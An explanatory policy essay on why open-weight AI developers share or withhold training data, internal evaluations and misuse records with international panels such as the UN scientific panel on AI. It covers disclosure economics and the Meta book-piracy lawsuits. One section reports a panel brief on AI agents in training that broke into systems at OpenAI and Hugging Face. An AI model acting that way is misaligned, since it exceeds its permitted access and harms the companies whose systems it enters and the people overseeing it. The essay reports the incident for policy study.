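# Why open-weight AI developers differ in their incentives to share non-public evidence with international panels

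## International AI panels and what a weight release makes public

International scientific panels on artificial intelligence (AI) bring together researchers from many countries to assess the technology for governments. They collect and summarise evidence, but they do not build models and have no legal power to make companies share information. Much of what they can learn therefore depends on what AI developers choose to publish or share.

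Meta in the United States, Mistral in France, and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China have released the weights of important models. Weights are the trained numbers that make up an AI model, and anyone who has them can run or modify the model. These four companies are open-weight developers, though such developers may keep some of their models closed. OpenAI and Anthropic, among others, instead keep the weights of their main models private and sell access through a service.

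Developers that publish a model's weights can still withhold evidence that international panels need, including training data, the results of internal tests and records of misuse. Some developers have more reason than others to share this evidence, and the openness of their models does not fully explain the difference.

### The UN Panel and the International AI Safety Report

The UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel) by resolution 79/325 of 26 August 2025. In February 2026 it appointed the 40 members to three-year terms, and they first met in March. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. Members serve in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from any government or other source. The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates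 the secretariat. At the time of the February vote, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said the Panel would let all member states engage on an equal footing, whatever their technological capacity (Euronews, 2026). Many of those states cannot test an advanced model themselves.

In its July 2026 preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes its mandate as "synthesizing and analysing existing research" on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The panel is to produce an annual report that informs policy without prescribing it, plus thematic briefs when it sees a need. Its remit excludes military uses. The members wrote the preliminary report in about three months, through one three-day plenary and more than 60 virtual meetings, in time for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. They postponed wider consultation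 with outside experts. The next annual report is due for the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, according to the UN's page on the *Preliminary Report*.

The words "existing research" set the limits of the job. Nothing in the mandate as the Panel describes it provides for inspections, for requests that a company must answer, or for penalties. General Assembly resolutions do not bind private companies in any case. (The European Union's own scientific panel on AI is in a different position, because a statute stands behind it.)

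The International AI Safety Report is older than the UN Panel and narrower in scope. It grew out of the British government's summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and focuses on the capabilities and risks of the most advanced general-purpose systems. Bengio chairs it, and more than 100 experts contribute. An advisory panel with nominees from over 30 countries and several international organisations comments on drafts, and the UK's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat. An interim version appeared in May 2024, followed by full editions in January 2025 and February 2026. Its contributors, like the UN Panel, work from published evidence and cannot compel companies to share more.

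The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, argued in August 2024 that a broad UN process and a separate assessment led by scientists would serve different purposes. It said the UN could offer legitimacy and cover a wide range of subjects, while the separate body could work faster and in more technical depth. It added that a purely technical exercise under the UN might dilute the content on risk. Roughly that arrangement now exists, although the two overlap more than the proposal implied, because Bengio leads one and co-leads the other.

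Companies can contribute to the International AI Safety Report by reviewing drafts. The industry reviewers of the 2026 edition included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta. Meta was the only one of the four open-weight developers to take part, as Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba were not among the reviewers. These three did not necessarily refuse, since the list of reviewers does not show whom the organisers invited. Reviewers can also correct a draft without providing new evidence.

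### How far the panels depend on developers

In section 2.1 of its preliminary report, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes that the law requires some disclosures, but that "government experts primarily receive the testing data that developers choose to share". The companies being evaluated also largely design the evaluation methods. The Panel concludes that, without independent assessment like that in the pharmaceutical and aeronautical industries, assurance of safety depends largely on the goodwill of developers. The Panel cites the International AI Safety Report for this passage, so the agreement between the two reports is not independent confirmation.

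The sentence concerns government experts, such as the staff of national AI safety institutes. An international panel is usually one step further from the evidence. A developer decides what to show a government tester, they agree on what the tester may publish, and the panel reads what the tester publishes. Evidence can drop out at each stage without the panel knowing it existed.

The references in the preliminary report give a rough idea of which developers supply which evidence. The Panel cites policies by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind on the risk thresholds at which a developer holds a model back. It cites a paper on Clio, Anthropic's system for studying conversations in aggregate, on patterns of real-world use. Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba appear in a box on open-source AI, mostly through technical papers about their models. In the same box, the Panel warns that people could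 use open models for cyberattacks. One of its two sources for that warning is Anthropic's account of an espionage campaign that used Claude, a closed model. The use of a closed developer's misuse record to illustrate a risk of open models may reflect the short time available as much as any reluctance among open-weight developers.

Company records could narrow some of the gaps that the Panel lists at the end of the report. The Panel cannot yet say how much AI helps non-state actors misuse chemical and biological technologies, although some developers run their own tests on this. It finds snapshots of AI's effects on individuals, such as engagement figures and case studies, but nothing that shows how those effects build up over time. Usage logs would probably help with the second question, though they would not settle either one.

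Developers also have no obvious place to share such evidence. The Panel calls structured dialogue between frontier developers, member states and scientists critical, but describes the existing venues (AI summits, standards bodies, the industry's Frontier Model Forum and others) as partial and ad hoc. It suggests a permanent UN platform as one option. For now, a developer willing to show a panel confidential material would have to work out the terms itself.

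### A brief built on company disclosures

The Panel published its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September 2026. The brief covers a breach in which AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing broke into systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download. The Panel drew on disclosures by both companies, wider research, and an independent investigation by METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. Its summary of the brief does not mention any inquiry by the Panel itself.

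These were good conditions for a panel that cannot compel disclosure. The breach had crossed from OpenAI into another company, so both had something to disclose, and METR had investigated before the Panel wrote. Had everything stayed inside OpenAI's network, the Panel might have had only one company's account to read, or none. The Panel observes that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern, which is a reason to pool incident records but does not give anyone the means to collect them.

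Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, criticized the brief for treating the breach mainly as a failure of the model and setting aside who built and deployed the system and what incentives they had to secure it properly. This criticism is partly unfair, because in the accompanying press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, the Panel gives neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson. But their point about incentives is relevant to evidence sharing. To find out why a company neglected a precaution, a panel would likely need internal messages, budgets or risk assessments, and a company has much less reason to disclose those than to describe what its agents did.

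### Degrees of openness

In section 2.2 of its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI distinguishes four types of AI model by how open they are, though people often speak of models as either open or not. The table below follows the Panel's comparison but uses "closed" instead of "proprietary".

| Type of model | What is open | Control available to third parties | Developer's ability to limit misuse |
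|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Nothing substantial | None | Maximum, but currently insufficient |
| Open-weight | The final weights; others can adapt the model but not reproduce it | Medium | Almost none |
| Open-source | The weights and some of what others need to reproduce the model, such as training data | Medium to high | Almost none |
| Open development (rare) | The entire process of development | Maximum | Almost none |

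A closed model's weights stay with its developer, and others can use the model only through the developer's service. An open-weight model's weights can be downloaded by anyone, usually without the data or the full method used to build it. A fully open model also comes with the data and method, so someone with enough computing power could build it again. Fully open models correspond to the Panel's category of open development and the more complete cases in its open-source category.

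Even the preliminary report uses "open-source" loosely. The Panel's box on open-source AI covers Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and the DeepSeek and Mistral models, most of which belong in the open-weight row. The Panel also says open-source systems are transparent enough for outsiders to oversee and audit. For an open-weight model, this is true of the model itself but not of how the developer made or tested it.

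A developer gives up nearly all its control over misuse when it releases a model's weights. On the Panel's ratings in the last column, it loses hardly any more by publishing the training data too. The data would let outsiders retrain the model, but they can already weaken its safeguards by fine-tuning it (training the existing model further). If Meta or DeepSeek withholds its data, it is therefore probably not mainly to keep control of the model. Commercial and legal reasons are more likely.

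The table has no column for evaluations or records of misuse. It measures openness by what outsiders can do with a model, but a panel also needs to know what the developer has learned about it.

### What a release publishes and what it leaves behind

A typical weight release consists of the weight files, a description of the model's architecture, the code needed to run it and a licence. Most developers add a model card, a short document on intended uses and limitations, and many add a technical report with test scores they choose to report.

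Releasing a model's weights helps independent researchers a great deal, because they can run the model on their own machines, repeat the published tests, write new ones and study its internal activity. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives the example of classifiers that read a model's internal activations to predict whether it is being honest. For a closed model, outsiders can check such a method only if the developer grants trusted evaluators deeper access. With an open-weight model they need no permission, and the developer cannot withdraw the model if it dislikes the findings. A panel benefits from this research once it is published.

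Other evidence stays with the developer. The Panel notes that private firms produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025, and that many decisions about training data, safeguards, deployment thresholds and the release of capabilities therefore sit inside those firms. For an open-weight developer, four kinds of non-public evidence matter most:

- Training data is the text, images, code and other material from which the model learned. The weights are a product of this material and contain no inventory of it. One consequence is that an outsider who sees a high test score often cannot tell whether the model solved the problems or had memorised the answers during training.
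- Internal evaluations are tests of a model's abilities, risks or safeguards that the developer runs or commissions for itself. Outsiders can test the released model, but they cannot see which risks the developer looked for, what it found in earlier versions, or what it knew on the day of release.
- Misuse records are logs, investigations and outside reports of people using the model to cause harm. They come largely from first-party services, meaning the apps and paid interfaces through which a developer runs its own model, since it cannot watch copies running on other people's computers.
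- Unreleased models include those still in training or testing and those that the developer has decided to keep closed. Here an open-weight developer is in the same position as a closed one, and the published weights of an older model may be a poor guide to the newer one.

A closed developer keeps all of this private, along with its weights, so almost any close study of its models requires its consent. An open-weight developer has already let outsiders test its released models. It might share the rest more readily because it has less left to protect, or it might think that it has done enough and that the remaining evidence is its only advantage over rivals who can download its work. Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba release broadly similar packages, but these four open-weight developers answer to different governments and make money in different ways. A dataset or misuse log that one of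 them could safely show a panel might expose another to a lawsuit.

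## How publishing weights changes the costs and benefits of sharing evidence

Whether a developer shares a piece of evidence with an international panel depends on what it expects to gain and lose by doing so. A simple model keeps the main considerations apart. The developer shares if

G + P > cK + L + N

The left side holds the benefits. G is the credibility the developer gains by sharing. P is the expected penalty it avoids, which is the chance that someone would punish it for staying silent multiplied by the severity of the punishment. The punishment could be a fine or the loss of a customer.

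The terms on the right side are the costs. K is the competitive cost to the developer if rivals learn the evidence, and c is the chance that they learn it through a leak. L is legal exposure, the risk that someone uses the evidence against the developer in a lawsuit or investigation. N is the political cost at home, such as displeasing a government that does not want a national company to give technical information to foreigners.

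Only K is multiplied by c, because rivals learn nothing unless the evidence leaks. L and N can arise even if nothing leaks. Even when the panel keeps the evidence confidential, a court can order the company to produce a document it prepared for the panel, and a ministry can object to the contact. The model applies to one piece of evidence at a time, so a company may share its test results but withhold its training data.

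Research on outside testing of AI models covers several of these terms. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) lists greater trust among governments, customers and the public as a benefit of giving evaluators more access. The costs it lists include leaks of proprietary information, which it describes as unlikely, and demands on staff time. It suggests that the benefits may outweigh the costs, since companies often undertake outside assessments that no law requires. The model has no term for staff time, but sharing records that already exist probably takes little of it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) makes a similar point about information that companies already possess.

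*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share with an International Network of AISIs?* (Thurnherr, 2025), a paper on sharing between AI safety institutes, warns that each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. Both the UN Panel and the International AI Safety Report involve dozens of people. Charnock and colleagues describe safeguards that other industries use, such as non-disclosure agreements, accounts that expire and rooms where visitors read documents on site. These would lower c for a panel too. But a panel exists to publish, so a document that its members may read but not cite is less useful to it and probably earns the developer less credibility.

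### Which terms a weight release changes

Publishing the weights lowers K for everything that rivals can learn from them. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator with privileged access to a closed model can work out parts of its architecture from the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. They also list theft of the weights among the risks of deep access. An open-weight developer faces neither risk for the models it has released.

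K stays high for information that the weights do not reveal. Charnock and colleagues distinguish access to a model from information about it, which includes training data, internal evaluation results and details of safeguards. They warn that competitors could copy the design and training choices that such information exposes. Two of the most valuable examples are data mixtures, the proportions in which a developer combines different kinds of training data, and training environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises and is graded automatically. Someone who downloads the weights benefits from both but cannot easily reconstruct them.

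P may fall as well. A government dissatisfied with a closed developer can restrict its service, which affects nearly everyone who uses the model. If it restricts an open-weight developer's service, the copies that people have already downloaded keep working. Open-weight models therefore have fewer deployment chokepoints, or points at which someone can put pressure on a developer by stopping the use of its model. How much P falls depends on the legal penalties and on how much the developer earns from its own services.

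Publishing weights does not reduce L. A record showing that a developer used disputed material, or ignored a warning from its own testers, is still just as useful to an opponent in court.

Publishing weights could raise or lower G. Outsiders can check a developer's test results against the released model, which makes the results more believable and therefore more worth sharing. But the developer may already have earned most of the available credit for openness when it published the weights.

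### An invented example

The numbers in this table are invented and do not describe any real company. They use an arbitrary unit of value, except for c, which is a probability.

| Term | Closed developer | Open-weight developer |
|---|---|---|
| G, credibility gained | 1 | 1 |
| P, expected penalty avoided | 2 | 0.2 |
| c, chance of a leak | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| K, competitive cost | 20 | 6 |
| L, legal exposure | 0.5 | 1 |
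| N, political cost at home | 0 | 0.5 |
| Total benefit, G + P | 3 | 1.2 |
| Total cost, cK + L + N | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| Net benefit of sharing | +0.5 | −0.9 |

Only the closed developer shares its evidence, even though the open-weight developer has less reason for secrecy because a leak would cost it less than a third as much.

The weight release explains only part of the difference. Compared with the closed developer, the open-weight developer's K is lower by 14, but a leak has only a one-in-ten chance of happening, so the expected saving is 1.4. Its P is lower by 1.8. Together, these changes reduce the net benefit from +0.5 to +0.1, so the developer would still share, but only barely. The rest of the difference comes from the higher L and N, which represent circumstances an open-weight developer might face, such as a dispute over its training data or a suspicious home government, rather than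 effects of releasing weights. With the other terms held fixed, a release makes sharing less attractive whenever P falls by more than c times the fall in K.

The two developers would also respond to different remedies. Even if the panel could prevent all leaks, the open-weight developer's net benefit would still be −0.3, because L and N alone exceed its benefits. Removing L instead would raise it to +0.1. The closed developer is far more sensitive to leaks and would stop sharing if c rose above 0.125.

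Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) had something like this in mind when they proposed safe harbours, which are rules that protect a company from liability for what it reports. They suggested that without such protection, companies may have strong reasons to suppress information that would improve everyone's awareness of risk. They also favoured tiered disclosure, in which a wide audience would receive general findings and trusted technical bodies would receive detailed scenarios and parameters. Tiers would reduce K, and perhaps N. These are proposals, not evidence that a safe harbour has changed any AI company's behaviour. A safe harbour in one country also would not bind courts in another, which is a serious limitation for a company that sells worldwide.

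### Why silence should count as bad news

A panel cannot fine a developer for refusing to share evidence, but it can draw conclusions from the refusal. If those conclusions damage the developer, they are a kind of penalty and belong in P. Economists have studied this possibility as "voluntary disclosure" since the early 1980s, and their first results suggested that companies would reveal a surprising amount without any legal duty.

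*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller whose boxes can hold anything from zero to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and cannot lie about it, but may be vague or say nothing. If the seller says nothing, buyers conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples could have promised "at least three" and charged more. If the seller promises at least six, buyers conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. Buyers assume the worst quality consistent with what the seller has disclosed. The seller therefore gains nothing by being vague and reveals the true number, even if it is low and there are no competitors.

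Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for what he called a persuasion game, in which someone with a stake in a decision chooses what evidence to show the person making it. In his main example, a salesman has several pieces of data about a product, which he can withhold but not misreport. Milgrom proved that in equilibrium the salesman discloses everything relevant to the buyer's decision.

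The proof compares the buyer's beliefs with the truth. The salesman can always reveal everything, so he never makes a report that leaves the buyer with a lower opinion of the product than the full data would. A buyer who understands the salesman's strategy also forms opinions that are correct on average. If none of these opinions is too low and their average is correct, none can be too high, so the salesman's reports conceal nothing that matters. Milgrom called the buyer's suspicion that anything missing is unfavourable "extreme skepticism".

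Economists often call this process unravelling. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, from a Stanford University course, illustrates it with students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. Suppose that only students above 3.8 reveal their grades. The silent students then average 2.9, so everyone above 2.9 would do better by revealing theirs. Once they do, the remaining silent students average 2.45, and more of them have reason to reveal their grades. This continues until only the weakest student has nothing to gain from doing so.

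AI developers do not disclose evidence as this argument predicts, and later work in economics explains much of why. If they did, a panel would have considerable power even without the right to compel evidence. A developer with reassuring test results would publish them, one with mediocre results would publish them to avoid being taken for worse, and the panel could assume the worst about any developer that stayed silent.

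### Why companies can stay silent anyway

Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that unravelling stops partway when disclosure is costly. In the simplified version that Smith teaches, a firm compares the value of being seen as it is, minus the cost of disclosure, with the value that the market gives to a silent firm. The firm at the threshold T is indifferent:

T − d = average value of all firms below T

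Here d is the cost of disclosure, measured in grade points. With the students' grades, the average below T is (2 + T)/2, which gives T = 2 + 2d. If d is 0.3, everyone below 2.6 stays silent. An employer knows that the silent students average 2.3, but cannot tell which of them have 2.5 and which have 2.0. A student with a 2.5 stays silent because being taken for a 2.3 is better than revealing the grade and ending up with the equivalent of a 2.2. Once d reaches 1, nobody reveals a grade, and an employer learns nothing from silence.

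In Verrecchia's model, the cost of disclosure can be that competitors use the information. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers also withhold information when disclosing it would not affect their firm's future earnings. According to Smith, part of the answer is that outsiders may not know whether a manager has any information, and a manager who has none cannot prove it. Managers with bad news can then stay silent without outsiders being able to tell that they are withholding it.

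Even slight doubt about whether a student has a transcript lets a good number of students hide low grades. Suppose that one student in ten has no transcript, for reasons unrelated to grades, and that revealing a grade is free. Smith's formula then gives a threshold of about 2.48, below which students conceal their grades, so nearly a quarter of those with transcripts conceal them. If half the students have no transcript, the threshold rises to about 2.83. Smith adds that the same mathematics applies to managers who do not care what the market thinks of them.

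Audiences may also be less suspicious than the theory requires. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested unravelling in a laboratory game in which senders held private information and receivers had to act on it. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough of silence. Senders predicted receivers' reactions accurately on average, so withholding was a sensible choice. Outside the laboratory, most restaurants do not display their hygiene grades unless the law requires it.

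Companies sometimes volunteer bad news, which these simple models do not explain well. Smith suggests that managers may want a reputation for candour, or may fear a lawsuit for having kept quiet. In the second case legal exposure favours disclosure, so L would belong partly on the other side of the inequality. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) offers another explanation, deriving systematic disclosure of unfavourable news from uncertainty about what disclosure costs a firm, rather than from the level of the cost alone. A panel rarely knows how a developer's lawyers or government would view a disclosure. It should therefore be slow to conclude that a developer which reports failures has more of them than one which reports none.

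### A panel that buys nothing and punishes no one

Grossman's seller loses money as soon as buyers become suspicious. An international panel buys nothing, so its suspicion hurts a developer only if someone else acts on it, such as a government that purchases AI services or a bank choosing between suppliers. The UN Panel's mandate is to inform policy without prescribing it, so policymakers must still decide whether to act on its opinion. A developer that expects no consequences is like the managers in Smith's lecture who do not care about the market, and the panel can infer little from its silence.

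A panel would also find it hard to assume the worst in print. When evidence is missing, scientists normally report that they do not know, as the UN Panel did in the list of gaps at the end of its preliminary report. This is good scientific practice, but the same statement about insufficient evidence can then cover both a developer with alarming results and a developer with none. A panel could reduce the problem by naming the companies it asked and recording what each supplied. That would give readers with money or legal powers something to act on, and P would rise a little.

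The theory also requires claims that the audience can check. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can verify easily, with a doctor's boast of being "the best ulcer doctor in the world". Test scores for a released model are closer to the diamond's weight, and a developer's statement that it found no serious misuse is closer to the doctor's boast. For qualities that buyers cannot check, Grossman proposes a warranty against some visible failure, and he argues that buyers should distrust a seller who offers less than a full one. This argument does not apply well to AI models. Developers have released many sets of weights under the MIT and Apache licences, which disclaim all warranties, and hardly anyone treats this as a bad sign because these are standard terms for free software.

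Milgrom's result needs the still stronger assumption that the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". No panel can verify this for an AI company. Milgrom also considered a buyer who can absorb only a limited number of observations, and found an equilibrium in which the salesman always reports the most favourable ones. The UN Panel is more like this second buyer, because it had only a few months to write its first report. A developer's favourable evidence may be accurate but include only the best few results out of hundreds.

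The costs that Verrecchia described also appear here, as K, L and N. His explanation fits training data best, because every developer obviously has some, so nobody can take a developer's silence to mean that it has none to show. A panel that wants this evidence has to lower the cost of disclosing it.

Dye's explanation fits internal evaluations and misuse records better. A panel often does not know whether a developer tested its model for help with biological weapons. It can be surer that a closed developer has some record of misuse, because every request passes through the developer's own systems or those of a cloud partner. An open-weight developer can truthfully say that it does not see what happens on other people's computers, which makes it harder for the panel to tell whether the developer has misuse records from its own app. Releasing weights therefore changes the costs of sharing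 evidence and also makes a developer's claim to have none more believable.

An easy first step for a panel would be to ask only whether particular evidence exists, for example whether the developer ran a given type of test before release or keeps records of misuse on its own service. A yes or no answer gives rivals almost no useful information, so K is close to zero, although L may not be. A yes would remove the doubt about whether the developer has the evidence, which Dye's argument depends on. The panel could infer more from a refusal to answer than from a refusal to hand over the results, because a developer has fewer innocent reasons for refusing to answer.

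Publishing weights might also encourage disclosure, because outside researchers can download and test the model, and a developer might prefer to publish its own results before theirs define the model's reputation. *Disclosing to Informed Traders* (Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith, 2023) models a loosely similar situation, in which a manager faces investors with private information of their own. The manager still discloses only sufficiently favourable news, but public information can lead to more voluntary disclosure, contrary to common intuition. The comparison is limited because it depends on the audience's opinion having financial consequences, which it does much more reliably in stock markets than on panels.

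### Whether open-weight developers have less to hide from rivals

In the invented example, the open-weight developer has a K of 6 and the closed developer a K of 20. The best evidence for some gap of this kind is the detail in open-weight developers' technical reports. The "DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report", published in December 2024, covers far more than a user would need. It describes the model's architecture, including its 671 billion parameters (individual weights), of which 37 billion are active at a time. It also explains how DeepSeek's engineers saved computing power with low-precision arithmetic and how they scheduled work across chips. It puts the training run at about 2.8 million chip-hours, or roughly $5.6 million at an assumed rental price. In early 2025 DeepSeek released some of the software behind this work. OpenAI's "GPT-4 Technical Report", published in March 2023, disclosed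 neither the model's size nor the computing power used to train it, and gave competition as one of the reasons.

DeepSeek accepted that rivals would use its methods. It may also have had commercial reasons to publish, since Smith points out that the cost of disclosing good news depends on how competitors respond. If the news discourages them, the firm has a strong incentive to publish. If it reveals a profitable opportunity, the firm tends to keep quiet. A technical report can have some of both effects, because customers and recruits see how skilled the developer's engineers are while competitors learn how to match them. DeepSeek's decision to publish therefore shows that the benefits of releasing this material exceeded the competitive cost, which need not have been zero.

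The report's omissions are just as informative. DeepSeek stated that it trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and had raised the share of mathematics and programming, but it did not list the sources or give the proportions. Its cost figure excluded earlier research and trial runs, from which a competitor might have learned which ideas had failed. Its published tests measured knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, but not whether the model could help someone carry out an attack. A developer chooses what goes into such a report, so the contents show that K was low enough for the parts it published but cannot show that K is low for the rest.

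The omissions also don't prove that K is high. DeepSeek may have withheld its sources to avoid copyright claims, which would fall under L, or it may have had no dangerous-capability results to publish. *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* (Dye, 1986) offers an explanation of why firms that hold both commercially sensitive and harmless information disclose selectively. In AI, the two kinds of information are often hard to separate. A table of test results may be harmless in itself, but if it compares versions of a model trained on different data, rivals can learn which data worked.

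Many open-weight developers also sell closed models, which further weakens the case for a low K. In 2025, Alibaba withheld the weights of Qwen3-Max and Mistral withheld those of Mistral Medium 3, while both continued to release the weights of other models. A company that uses similar data and training environments for its open and closed models cannot reveal how it trained one without revealing much about how it trained the other. For evidence about training methods, its K may be close to that of a fully closed developer.

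K is therefore lower for open-weight developers mainly where publishing the weights has already revealed the information. It is close to zero for architecture and low for ordinary test results on a released model, which rivals can reproduce by paying for the computing time. There is little sign that K is lower for data mixtures and training environments. It could even be higher, because once rivals can download a developer's finished model, the method for making the next one is most of what the developer has left to sell.

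## Training data: why it stays private when weights do not

Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba have all publicly released model weights, though none has released the full training data for its main models. Competition is part of the reason, but for much of this data, lawsuits are a greater risk to the developer than rivals are, and the usual promises of confidentiality offer little protection in court.

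### What the record contains

The training-data record consists of the data and the documentation of how the developer collected, cleaned and combined it. A panel would learn different things from the data and the documentation, and a developer might withhold them for different reasons.

| Part of the record | What a panel could learn | Main reason to withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| Sources, such as websites and book collections | Whether test questions leaked into training | Copyright claims |
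| Filtering rules | Whether the developer removed hazardous material | Competitive cost |
| Mixture proportions | Which languages and subjects the model learned most about | Competitive cost |
| Licensed data | Who supplies AI companies, and on what terms | Confidentiality clauses |
| User data | Whether people's posts and chats trained the model | Privacy law |
| Synthetic data, including other models' outputs | How far the model depends on a rival's work | Claims by the rival, political accusations |

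A panel would usually want answers to particular questions about the data, such as whether it included a test on which the model scored well, rather than to read the data itself, which can run to trillions of words. Someone with the data can search it for long runs of words that also appear in the test, but researchers without it have to write a new test of the same difficulty and compare the scores. Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* and found drops of up to 8% for some models, though the most advanced ones showed little sign of the problem. A drop suggests that a model had already seen the old test but doesn't prove it, and researchers have to write a new test for each one they suspect.

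Filtering training data matters especially for open-weight models, because people who download the weights can fine-tune away most other safeguards. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats before training models of 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of later fine-tuning on such text, although they could still use dangerous information in the prompt. A panel that knew what DeepSeek or Alibaba had filtered out could judge whether their models have any of this protection.

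The proportions of different kinds of training data would show whom a model is likely to serve well. In its 2024 paper on Llama 3, Meta reported that about half the training tokens covered general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% languages other than English. It did not break down the 8% by language, and a panel advising nearly 200 countries would need that information.

Information about synthetic data would help a panel judge how cheaply a company can build an advanced model. DeepSeek's low cost figure for training V3, for example, would understate the full cost of developing such a model if V3 learned not only from ordinary text but also from the answers of a far more expensive model.

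### Why the weights reveal so little

During training, a model repeatedly predicts a missing word, and the software adjusts the weights slightly after each attempt. The weights therefore hold the combined effect of trillions of small corrections, but no record of which text caused each one. They are also much smaller than the data. DeepSeek-V3 learned from about 22 tokens per parameter. Each parameter takes up roughly one byte in the released files, while 22 tokens of English take up nearly 90 bytes.

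Some text survives anyway, usually because it appeared many times. Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, found that one version of Llama 3.1 had memorised a few famous books almost entirely, including the first Harry Potter novel. Most books left far less behind. Even a perfect match does not identify the source, since a passage from a popular novel could come from a pirated copy or from fans who quoted it online. Tests that try to tell whether a model saw a particular document generally do little better than guessing, as Duan and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*

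The tokenizer, which splits text into pieces, reveals more. Developers build it by merging the most frequent combinations of characters in a sample of text, and the order of the merges reflects what was in the sample. *Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase et al., 2024) used this order to estimate that 47% of the sample behind Mistral NeMo's tokenizer was not in English. But a developer may train the model on a different mixture from the tokenizer's, so the estimate is only a clue to the training data proportions a panel wants.

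### The book-piracy litigation against Meta

Meta used to disclose more about its training data. Its February 2023 paper on the first Llama model listed the main sources and their shares, including 67% from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, and 4.5% from books. Some of the books came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 titles taken from a pirate site. Richard Kadrey and other authors sued Meta in July 2023 and cited the paper in their complaint. When Meta released Llama 2 less than two weeks later, it described the data only as a new mix from publicly available sources. The suit probably came too late to cause that change, but it showed that listing sources could expose a developer to a lawsuit.

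The court then obtained much more than Meta had published. According to the June 2025 opinion in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Meta first tried to license books. Its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million, but only one publisher proposed a price. In October 2022 Meta had downloaded Library Genesis (LibGen), a "shadow library" that offers free books regardless of copyright, to find out whether its contents were useful for training. In spring 2023, after the matter had reached chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, Meta decided to train on them. It stopped seeking licences once it had confirmed that LibGen contained most of the works certain publishers could have licensed to it. In early 2024 it also downloaded Anna's Archive, a compilation of several shadow libraries.

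Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that Meta's copying of the thirteen authors' books to train Llama was fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission, because Llama served a very different purpose from the books. Expert witnesses could not get Llama to produce more than about 50 words and punctuation marks from them. But he also wrote that such copying would probably be illegal in most cases, because AI models can flood a market with competing works. The authors lost largely because they presented no evidence that this would happen to their books. The ruling binds only those thirteen people, so anyone else whose work Meta used can still sue and bring better evidence.

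The authors' remaining claims concern how Meta got the books. It used BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that by default uploads pieces of a file to other users while it downloads the rest. The authors say Meta distributed their books this way. In March 2026 Chhabria "reluctantly" let them add a claim that Meta had also helped others infringe (*Order Granting Motion for Leave to File Fourth Amended Complaint*, 2026). Meta disputes how much it uploaded and whether any of it came from the plaintiffs' books.

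The demands for evidence have since become very specific. On 19 October 2026 a magistrate judge ordered Meta to name everyone who had approved certain downloads from shadow libraries, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge orders Meta to name everyone who decided to download LibGen* (2026), a summary on a website that tracks such cases for authors. Meta must also explain how it acquired nine terabytes of shadow-library data that it deleted in July 2023. When Meta identified only nine magazine issues from a 17-year period as training material, a federal judge called this "rather fanciful", Law360 reported in *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*.

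The plaintiffs allege that Stephen Roller, a former Meta researcher, testified that he torrented Books3 while he worked there and deleted his copy "[d]ue to all this litigation". Meta replies that Roller did not know when he had downloaded it and said it could have been for himself or another employer, as Van der Sar reports in *Ex-Meta Researcher Torrented Pirated Books Dataset*. Whichever account is right, staff who expect a lawsuit have a reason to keep less data, which leaves less for a panel to request.

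The litigation is growing. In October 2026 another 231 authors sued over Llama and Muse, Meta's newer family of models, according to PayAuthors' *231 authors file four parallel suits against Meta over Llama and Muse* (2026). Elsevier, Hachette and other publishers have also filed related cases. The court will hear arguments on 25 February 2027 about which claims it can decide without a trial. The first trial, probably of a suit by the publisher Entrepreneur Media, is set for 3 May, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria moves the first Meta book-piracy trial up to May 3* (2026).

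Closed developers face the same danger. Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book, to settle authors' claims over pirated copies. At that rate, a list of 100,000 pirated books would be worth $300 million to the people suing. Copyright therefore explains why both kinds of developer hide their sources, but not why open-weight developers would hide them more. Open-weight developers may have a little more to fear, though, because anyone can search their weights for memorised books without permission.

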